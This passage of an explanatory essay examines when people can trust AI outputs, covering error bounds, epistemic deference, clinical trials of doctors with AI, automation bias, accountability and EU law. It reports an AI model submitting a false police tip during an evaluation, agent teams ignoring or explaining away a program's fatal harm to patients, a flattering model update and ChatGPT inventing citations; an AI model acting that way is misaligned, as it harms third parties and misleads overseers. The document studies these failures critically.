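That may be slightly too strong. If true claims are generally easier to defend than false ones, as supporters of AI debate hope, then a better argument is some evidence that its conclusion is true. But the landlord doesn't know how strong that evidence is. GPT-3.5's answer about the trampoline changed with the phrasing of an earlier question, and how well a model argues could depend on something just as irrelevant.

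The landlord can test this to some extent by asking another model to improve the weaker argument, or by asking again with the sides in reverse order. If the winner changes, the first impression was not very reliable. If it doesn't, the models may still share a mistake. The landlord can learn more by looking up what the arguments rely on, such as a paragraph about office hours or a case on late payments.

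A lawyer is much better placed than the landlord to evaluate a model's arguments. Grimmelmann and colleagues are fairly relaxed about lawyers and judges using models for arguments, because they are trained to evaluate them. The landlord may be able to confirm that a case exists but not whether it applies. If the landlord asks for arguments on both sides, the model is therefore more likely to end up deciding the question.

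## When a track record justifies deferring to a system

People don't check most outputs one by one. A clinic that screens moles with a model sends most patients home without a biopsy, and a city may evacuate because of a hurricane model's forecast. Both rely on the model's record in earlier cases with known outcomes.

Suppose a hospital tests a model that reads chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the model gets all 300 test X-rays right. It then reads a new patient's X-ray as clear. The argument for believing it has four premises:

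1. The hospital graded the test cases correctly.
2. The test cases resemble the new one.
3. The system hasn't changed since the test.
4. Nothing about the new case suggests an exception.

Any of these can be false. If radiologists wrote the answer key by looking at the same X-rays, they and the model may have overlooked the same small collapses that a CT scan would have shown. If every test patient was standing, the results may not hold for someone lying on a stretcher, because the escaped air collects in a different part of the chest. The system can change when the developer updates the model, or when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images.

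The hospital can investigate the first three premises in advance. For the fourth, somebody has to look at each patient.

### What 300 correct answers show

If a model's true error rate is e and the test cases are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 percent and 300 cases:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A model that is wrong 1 percent of the time would therefore get a perfect score on about 5 percent of such tests, and a worse model would do so less often. A perfect score thus puts an upper limit of about 1 percent on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence, though the true rate could be much lower. With no errors in n cases, the limit is roughly 3/n, which is why the landlord's billing agent would have to send about 30,000 bills without a disaster to show a disaster rate below 1 in 10,000. One error in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about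 1.6 percent.

The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are independent. If the X-rays came from only 30 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's X-rays right or all of them wrong, the hospital effectively has about 30 cases, and the limit rises to about 10 percent. The limit is also misleading if a developer tests 20 models and reports only the best. If each model had an error rate of 1 percent and they made their errors independently, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one got all 300 cases right.

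Even a sound test of 300 representative cases gives little evidence about rare ones, which may include the disease itself. If one patient in 100 has a collapsed lung, the test includes about three. A program that called every X-ray clear would get 297 right. The hospital's model caught all three, but a model that misses 63 percent of collapsed lungs would still do that about 5 percent of the time. So the hospital can be confident that the model is rarely wrong overall and still know very little about how often it misses a collapsed lung.

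The hospital can fix this by testing the model on another 300 X-rays that all show a collapse, but it can't do the same for a problem nobody has thought of. If one patient in 200 has some odd feature that causes the model to make mistakes, a representative test of 300 has a 22 percent chance of including no such patients.

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that good test results can't by themselves justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. Developers usually draw test cases from the same source as the training data, and two models that do equally well on them can behave very differently in use. Real-world data often have "fat tails", where extreme cases turn up more often than a bell curve would predict, so a test can include many odd cases and still miss most kinds. Scientists also can't work out from a network's internal numbers where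 it will fail.

This is a strong argument against relying on the model for new kinds of patients, but it seems to go too far if taken as a reason never to rely on a track record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did. A hospital can reasonably rely on the model's record for patients like the ones it tested, as long as it keeps testing the model on new samples.

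### How a novice can verify an expert

The hospital can grade the model because it has CT scans and radiologists. A patient who can't read an X-ray has a harder problem. Goldman (2001) discusses this problem for human experts in *Experts*, and lists five kinds of evidence a novice who can't judge the subject might use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records.

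Several of these work less well for AI. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow a debate may still notice that one expert rebuts every point and the other doesn't, but warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect polish. Language models give such answers whether or not they are right. Agreement among experts is weak evidence when they aren't independent, as when a guru's followers believe whatever the guru does. In a milder example, Kohli's nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

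Evidence of bias carries over better to AI systems. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of studies funded by drug companies. A developer's report on its own model calls for similar caution.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, but it isn't obvious how novices who can't judge an expert's answers could judge the expert's record. He argues that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it easily at another. In his example, an ordinary person today can only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Similarly, someone who doesn't understand air conditioners can tell whether a repair worked. If someone is repeatedly right about such things, especially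 when there were thousands of possible answers, luck becomes a poor explanation.

A patient could use the X-ray model's track record to decide whether to trust it if later scans or surgery showed who had a collapsed lung. This method doesn't help with claims that never become easy to check. Even a superb record of calculating late fees wouldn't show that a model can correctly interpret the word "received".

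Goldman also argues that experts with a proven record can vouch for others. If they train someone, the trainee probably has similar knowledge. Extending this argument to a developer's next model would be risky. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, for example, was worse than the version it replaced.

### Is AI more like an expert or an instrument?

If a track record covers only cases like the tested ones, people need another reason to trust the system in different cases. They seem to have such a reason with human experts, even when they can't follow the experts' reasoning. Ross (2022) points out that we routinely accept judgments we can't follow from highly trained specialists, and suggests that these specialists are a better comparison for opaque AI than ordinary human reasoners are.

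Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They also think that a system could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

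Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. They think a person who has properly made an AI system part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" with it that can be both an expert and an authority. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, deny that medical AI is an authority, because it finds correlations rather than the causes medicine looks for, and would treat it as one more useful tool.

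Part of this dispute is about words. If the model has a better record than the radiologist on patients like this one, the patient has a good reason to prefer its reading, whether or not it understands lungs. Correlations may also be enough for some medical tasks. A reliable link between an X-ray pattern and a collapsed lung is enough to detect one, but choosing a treatment requires knowing its effects.

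The comparison with instruments and experts matters more for untested cases. People know why a mercury thermometer works, so they know it will stop working at about −39°C, when mercury freezes. A radiologist understands anatomy, which is a reason to expect them to judge sensibly, or at least request another scan, when a patient is unlike any they have seen. Duede argues that neither reason applies to deep learning, so trust in it needs its own basis.

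A hospital could test some of this by mixing in X-rays of the wrong body part, or of patients with rare anatomy, and checking whether the model flags them or confidently calls them clear. A model that flags them has shown something like a radiologist's caution, at least about the oddities the hospital thought to include.

### Replacing your own reasons

Suppose the model's record is good and applies to the new patient. The model classifies the X-ray as clear, but the doctor thinks it shows a collapse. Should the doctor's opinion still count?

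An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than you on a subject that you have reason to defer to it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, says that the reason a human authority's belief provides "replaces my other reasons" instead of being added to them. This replacement, which philosophers call *preemption*, applies when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working out the answer yourself. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. She allows that even a GPS device can be authoritative for someone, though in a weaker sense than a person.

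The reason also doesn't depend on what the authority believes, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book in which Zagzebski first set out this view. If the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had a reason to believe that instead.

The main argument for preemption is that overriding a better judge makes your own record worse. Suppose the model is right on 95 percent of X-rays and the doctor on 80 percent, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 X-rays:

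| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 760 | 40 |
| Doctor wrong | 190 | 10 |

The doctor and the model disagree on 230 X-rays, and the model is right on 190 of those. A doctor who always follows the model gets 950 right, while one who overrides it in a random half of the disagreements gets 875.

The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that a person can also suspend judgment, which avoids a false belief. Zagzebski answers that an authority can suspend judgment too, so a person still does best by following it. But she accepts that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than gaining true ones could reasonably withhold belief more often.

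The table partly supports Keren's objection. The doctor and the model are right 98.7 percent of the time when they agree (760 of 770), but the model is right only 83 percent of the time when they disagree. A doctor who had completely replaced their own opinion with the model's would be 95 percent sure in both cases. The doctor's disagreement shouldn't reverse the model's answer, but it could be a good reason to order a CT scan.

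Overriding the model can also improve results if the doctor knows when to do it. If the doctor can pick out 30 disagreements and is right on 20 of them, overriding the model in those 30 cases raises the total correct from 950 to 960. This fits the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument in *To preempt or not to preempt* that, as a general policy, people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's.

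### Deferring with exceptions

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects "AI preemptionism", the view that when a reliable AI system counts as an authority, its output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange finds the view appealing because some narrow systems are very accurate and don't get tired, but thinks three standard objections to preemption are more serious for AI.

Preemption, or replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict, carries three risks. First, the authority may not have considered everything the user knows, though users impressed by a system's accuracy may assume that it has. Second, preemption can trap people who trust a bad source. They might notice incoherence or hesitation in a human authority, but Lange argues that AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. Third, a doctor who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained verdict may be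 left without any understanding of the case.

The last two objections apply more to a model that returns only "clear" or "collapsed" than to a chatbot, which can express doubt and give reasons, although both can mislead. The objection about missing information applies to any system, because even one that reads X-rays perfectly has no access to what the patient told the doctor.

Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, in which the output is one reason among others. In practice, the user defers by default but withholds or revisits that deference under any of four conditions:

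- **Domain mismatch:** the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In the X-ray example, domain mismatch is the easiest condition to apply. If the hospital tested the model only on adults, the doctor shouldn't rely on it for a six-year-old. The doctor can check this only if someone recorded which patients the test covered. "Chest X-rays" would be too broad a description if every test patient was standing.

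An individual doctor will struggle to notice recurring errors. If the model misses one collapsed lung in ten and the doctor sees five a year, they may go years without seeing a miss. The hospital could combine the results from all its doctors and find, for instance, that most of the misses came from one portable machine. The doctors would then have a reason to stop relying on the model for that machine's images, but not for others.

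The condition about conflicting authorities covers a radiologist whose record is about as good as the model's, but not the doctor in the table, who is much less accurate. Yet even that doctor's disagreement lowered the chance that the model was right from 95 to 83 percent. If the output is one reason among others, less accurate opinions should also count, but for less. Lange's rule is closer to preemption with exceptions than its name suggests.

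The doctor can add the most when they have evidence the model lacks. Suppose the patient has just had a lung biopsy, in which a needle can puncture the lung, and the model has only the image. Suppose also that the model misses one collapsed lung in ten but never calls a healthy lung collapsed. Out of 1,000 ordinary patients, ten have a collapsed lung, and the model misses one and clears 991, so the chance that a cleared patient has a collapsed lung is about 1 in 1,000. If 200 of every 1,000 biopsy patients have a collapsed lung, the model misses 20 and clears 820, so the chance is about 1 in 41.

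The model misses one collapsed lung in ten in both groups, but collapses are much more common after a biopsy, so a biopsy patient it clears is far more likely to have one than a cleared patient in the other group. The doctor still shouldn't ignore the model, because a clear result lowers the chance of a collapse from the 1 in 5 it was before the X-ray. They should combine the result with what they know about the patient, and perhaps repeat the X-ray a few hours later. This supports Lange's general view better than it supports a rule that the doctor either defers to the model or ignores it.

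Lange thinks that few current systems fully qualify as authorities, but that some narrow medical imaging systems come close. These have gone through rigorous clinical testing and give doctors a way to question odd results. Lange also hopes that looking for exceptions will keep doctors from losing their skills, but that depends on how often they find any, since a doctor who defers on 99 X-rays out of 100 may not get much practice.

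### Doctors with and without AI

Experiments can partly answer whether people do better by adding their own reasons. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult written cases of kidney disease. They randomly assigned 97 participants, mostly qualified kidney specialists, to work with or without suggestions from GPT-5. They counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

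| | Correct diagnosis in top three |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 37.2% |
| Doctors with GPT-5's suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

GPT-5's suggestions helped the doctors a lot, but the doctors would have done even better by copying GPT-5. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected only 85 of these after seeing the suggestion, even though they could have added GPT-5's first choice to their list without dropping their own. Of the 69 responses that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

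In principle, the doctors could have beaten GPT-5. If they had kept all their own right answers and accepted all of GPT-5's right ones, about 91 percent of their responses would have been correct. But only someone who already knew the diagnoses could reliably combine the answers that well.

This trial favors preemption because the doctors worked from written cases that already contained the relevant information. Bentegeac and colleagues note that real clinical data are more fragmented and noisy. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient and may notice something that never reaches the model. The doctors without AI also had no other resources, so the trial doesn't show how much GPT-5 would add to the references doctors normally use.

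Other trials have had less lopsided results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI system first diagnosed cases separately, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75 percent with traditional resources and 82 or 85 percent with the AI, depending on whether they or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but its lead over the clinicians who worked with it was small enough to be due to chance. Neither trial found that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

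Doctors can also defer too much. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis in the top three from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8 percent of diagnoses matched it if doctors could see it, compared with 38.8 percent if they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

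To find out whether its doctors should override its model, a hospital can record each disagreement, the doctor's final decision and the result of a later scan. If the doctors are right in 30 of the 100 cases where they override the model, they would have done better to follow it. If they are right in 70, they probably know something about those patients that the model's answers don't reflect.

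## Control and accountability

A doctor who suspects that a model has misread an X-ray can order a CT scan and ignore the model if the scan shows it was wrong. The doctor has *control* over the output, meaning the practical ability to detect, reject, correct or reverse a wrong output. Many people whose job is to review AI outputs have much less control.

Suppose the landlord's agent drafts eviction notices, and a clerk has to approve each one. The clerk can't tell from a notice alone whether the tenant owes the $2,400 it lists. If the notice listed two different amounts, the clerk could see that something was wrong, but not which amount was right. To reject the notice for a good reason, the clerk needs outside evidence, such as the bank statement or their own knowledge of the tenant.

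The clerk also needs enough time to check each notice and the authority to cancel it. If 60 notices arrive at 4:30 and the agent sends them at 5:00, the clerk has 30 seconds for each, which is too short to search a bank statement. If only the landlord can cancel a notice, a clerk who finds a mistake can report it but can't stop the notice. Timing matters more when a mistake is hard to reverse. The landlord can refund a wrong fee months later, but can't easily give back an apartment that someone else now rents.

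### When checking pays

Checking an output pays when the chance of catching an error, times the loss avoided, exceeds the cost of the check. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the check detects, L the loss from an error that gets through, and C the cost of one check. Then checking pays when:

e × d × L > C

Suppose 1 percent of the agent's bills are wrong, the clerk catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, and a wrong bill costs $100 to sort out. Checking a bill is then worth 80 cents on average. If the check takes two minutes and the clerk earns $30 an hour, it costs $1, so it isn't worth doing. A wrongful eviction might do $10,000 of harm. With the same error rates, checking an eviction notice is worth $80, and 15 minutes of the clerk's time costs $7.50.

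Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose losses count. If the tenant bears $9,500 of the $10,000 loss, checking a notice saves the landlord only $4 on average, which is less than the check costs. The landlord then has no financial reason to check, even though the check is worthwhile when the tenant's losses are included.

This rule undervalues spot checks because it counts only the errors on the bills the clerk checks. A clerk who checks 20 bills may discover that the program omits the $50 minimum, and the landlord can then correct every bill with the same mistake.

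People also tend to underestimate C. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 workers at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. Drafting was rarely the hard part. The workers spent their effort making drafts defensible before clients saw them, which the researchers call "release work". They tracked down sources when the AI's references failed, and decided which jobs they would never give to AI. The tools have improved much since 2023, but a business that counts only the hours saved on drafting will still overstate its savings.

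### The measurability gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model around the cost of checking work. It argues that AI is lowering the cost of producing work much faster than people can lower the cost of checking it.

In the simple version of the model, each task has a difficulty i between 0 and 1. The cost to automate it is:

cost to automate = i / K

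Here K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI systems. As K grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate. The cost to verify the result is:

cost to verify = w × t / S

In this formula, w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes to learn the true result, and S is the stock of human experience. t can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to the years an investor may wait to learn whether a company was a good investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict a result without waiting for it.

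A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, B. These two thresholds divide work into four regimes, shown here with examples from the landlord's business:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: calculating undisputed late fees | Runaway Risk Zone: writing opinions on "received" |
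| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a boiler | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing which neighborhood to invest in for 20 years |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can cheaply do 60 and people can afford to check 50, with 35 tasks in both groups. The gap is 10 points, but 25 tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where AI can cheaply do the task and people can't afford to check it. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but AI can't cheaply do, such as boiler repair. Being able to check a boiler repair doesn't make an unchecked legal opinion any safer. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the gap and the zone.

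They also expect the stock of experience to shrink, because people learn to check work partly by doing it. In the model, experience eventually settles at:

S = (hours of real work + hours of simulated practice) / rate at which experience goes stale

If automation halves the hours of real work and nobody replaces them with practice, experience eventually halves and, at a given wage, checking costs twice as much. *Seeing real value from AI*, an article by Murray from MIT's business school, cites research that found employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by around 16 percent. This could be an early sign of that loss of experience, though employers may have cut junior jobs for other reasons.

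### Will people remain the bottleneck?

The prediction that the gap will widen follows almost directly from the formulas. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the cost to verify, so the model can't represent computers that lower the cost to verify. The model therefore fits much of mathematics and software poorly. Lean checks proofs that no person could read in full, and Arbiter finds inputs that break programs that had passed every official test.

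Catalini and colleagues allow for "easy verification", citing proofs and protein folding as examples. In an extension, they let AI do the checking at a cost that falls as computing power grows. They warn that this creates false confidence, because a checker that shares the first system's blind spots will approve its mistakes. Kohli's finding that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes supports the warning. But Catalini and colleagues assume that the resulting penalty is large instead of estimating it.

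The warning applies much more to a model's opinion than to a test that a model runs. If a second model finds that the late-fee program bills $40 on a rent of $800, anyone can run the program and see the error without trusting the second model. Having the model look for errors also takes none of the clerk's time.

Some checking will stay slow or expensive however good AI becomes. Somebody has to decide what the lease requires before a test can compare the program with it. The result of a ten-year investment won't be known for ten years, and hiring more experts won't change that. Catalini and colleagues treat the delay as a labor cost because, in their view, an expert who approves the investment is responsible for it until the result is known. This makes sense for someone guaranteeing the outcome, but it doesn't distinguish checks that need more staff from checks that nobody can do yet.

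The model also yields opposite results on whether expertise helps, depending on how wages are treated. With a fixed wage, doubling experience halves the cost of checking. Elsewhere, Catalini and colleagues let wages rise faster than experience. If wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5, doubling experience multiplies the wage by 2.8 and raises the cost of checking by about 41 percent. Training more experts would therefore lower the cost only if it also held down their wages.

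### Do reviewers catch AI errors?

The clerk in the example catches 80 percent of errors, which may be far too optimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the most experienced 46 percent.

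Reviewers in the kidney-disease trial by Bentegeac and colleagues did much better, and rarely gave up a right answer after a bad suggestion from GPT-5. Being allowed to list three diagnoses probably helped, but these doctors had also given their own answers before they saw GPT-5's. A hospital could also have doctors record an opinion before they see the AI's.

Reviewers can do worse work when the AI they are checking is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for an object in cluttered images. People missed the object 7 percent of the time when half the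 images contained it, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. That study didn't involve AI, but a clerk looking for one wrong notice in a hundred has a similar task.

As a result, the detection rate d may fall along with the error rate e. If a better model cuts the share of wrong notices from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the clerk's detection rate drops from 90 to 70 percent, the number of errors that get through still falls from 10 to 3 per 1,000 notices. But the clerk now catches far fewer errors for the same wage, so the landlord will be tempted to hurry the clerk or drop the checks.

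Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes an extreme case of hurried review, in which doctors at the health insurer Cigna reportedly denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor formally made every decision, but that is too little time to read a medical file.

### Who produced, who approved and who can contest

*Accountability* means that an identifiable party has to explain how an output was used, can be challenged on it and bears the consequences. A party can have either accountability or control without the other. To work out who is accountable, it helps to ask separately who produced the output, who approved it and who can contest it.

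All three were easy to identify in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York over an injury on a flight. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Another lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the citations. The airline's lawyers contested them when they couldn't find the cases. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes, but that answer came from the same source as the invented cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

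These citations were about as easy to check as anything a lawyer writes, since a search in a legal database takes a minute or two, so the difficulty of checking can't explain why lawyers keep making this mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. The database doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it leaves out both the fake citations that nobody noticed and the many filings whose authors checked their citations.

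Courts are well equipped to catch such errors. The opposing side has a strong reason to look for them, as it does when testing expert evidence, and someone has signed the filing. Most people affected by AI outputs have neither advantage. Cigna's patients got a vaguely worded letter and had to go through an appeal before they could dispute the decision. Stanford Law School suggests asking what would happen if an institution used an AI system a hundred times as much. If the institution would make a hundred times as many decisions with the same number of people to hear complaints, its accountability isn't keeping up.

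Sometimes nobody approves an output, and the people who might contest it don't know it exists. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

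The harm was small because the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, not because anyone supervising Claude intervened. The police had the tip in their own records throughout, but nobody had a reason to look for it. If the tip had named an innocent person and reached a detective, a delay of 81 days could have been far too long.

Anthropic accepted responsibility in that it reported the incident and said it was changing its training. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it also announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This gives more control than a promise to read the logs sooner, because it stops such actions before they affect anyone.

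### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology and its makers, because the blame falls on a person who had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Public accounts concentrated on the serious mistakes they made, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. In principle, the pilots could have saved the plane, but they had very little time or reliable information.

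The clerk with 60 eviction notices is in a similar position. If a notice is wrong, the landlord can cite the clerk's approval, even though the landlord set the deadline.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, looked for this kind of mismatch in ordinary workplaces. They interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management, and found AI in three roles:

| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker answers for |
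|---|---|---|
| Assistant, as with software that flags possible bleeding on a scan | The worker | Their own decision |
| Arbiter, as with software that approves or denies loans | The AI | Explaining the AI's decision to customers |
| Manager, as with software that assigns shifts | The AI, by default | Any departure from its recommendation |

Bank staff had the clearest mismatch between control and accountability. One said of customers who asked why they had been turned down, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." Another couldn't explain why only one of two friends with very similar finances got a loan. Two branch managers thought the software sometimes misjudged people whose bankruptcies came from medical bills or natural disasters, but they had few ways to add that information or change the result.

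Workers under an AI manager could formally disagree, but they had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." At a restaurant chain, someone came by every week to check that staff were following the schedule.

People in these roles need different remedies. A radiologist mainly needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong, while a loan officer needs reasons to give the customer and a way to correct the file. Restaurant workers need to see several weeks of the scheduling software's assignments to find out whether it keeps giving the same colleague the best station.

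The study is small, and each role came from a single field, so it can't separate the effects of the role from those of the field. It also classifies doctors as having kept their authority because they made the final decision. The mammography experiment suggests that doctors can have that authority and still make a mistake by following the AI.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Dividing a job among AI agents can cause similar problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient away cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

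The agents had two goals, which were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 percent means treating at least 27 patients, so even a program that treated nobody unnecessarily would cost:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In each team, a project manager split the work into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs, a difference of about 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was around 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On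 another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the gap doesn't always grow with capability.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others in the group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they saw that the program would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Another AI model labeled these behaviors in the transcripts, so some labels may be wrong.

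Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either. The most reliable fix combined written safety requirements with a single safety lead, a coder with permission to change any part of the program. With every model, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents.

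The comparison assumes the single agent made the right choice. A hospital that cared more about cost might prefer the teams' programs, though that would be hard to defend when every missed case is fatal. The single agent's safety advantage improves control but not accountability. An agent can't pay damages or lose a medical license, so a person or company must still be accountable for the program.

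### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, aims to ensure both control and accountability for "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. They must also make reviewers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

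High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and both developers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would have covered the 81 days before the Philadelphia police heard about the tip, but the logs would have helped only if someone had read them.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company should check the current text before relying on these dates. Whatever the start date, the duties probably wouldn't apply to the landlord's agent, because renting out private housing isn't on the Act's list.

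The Act does more to protect reviewers' power than their time, since it sets no limit on how many cases one person may review. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do most of what the policies expect of them. He argued that requiring oversight can therefore make things worse, by making faulty systems seem safe and shifting the blame to the reviewers. The experiments on reviewers support his claim about what people can do, but they also suggest that better procedures would help.

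Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

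Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under European regulators' guidance, having an employee click "approve" isn't enough to avoid it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 may therefore apply even when a loan officer tells the applicant about a refusal.

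A right to contest a decision is of limited use without evidence. A rejected borrower who learns that the bank recorded the wrong income can correct it, but one who learns only that the score was too low has little basis for a challenge.

### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public over how much control people should keep. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,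 also called for people to keep control over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei's reply opposed letting AI govern society, but said an AI system may reasonably complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wants people to supervise AI that helps build its successors. Axios stood by its original article. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

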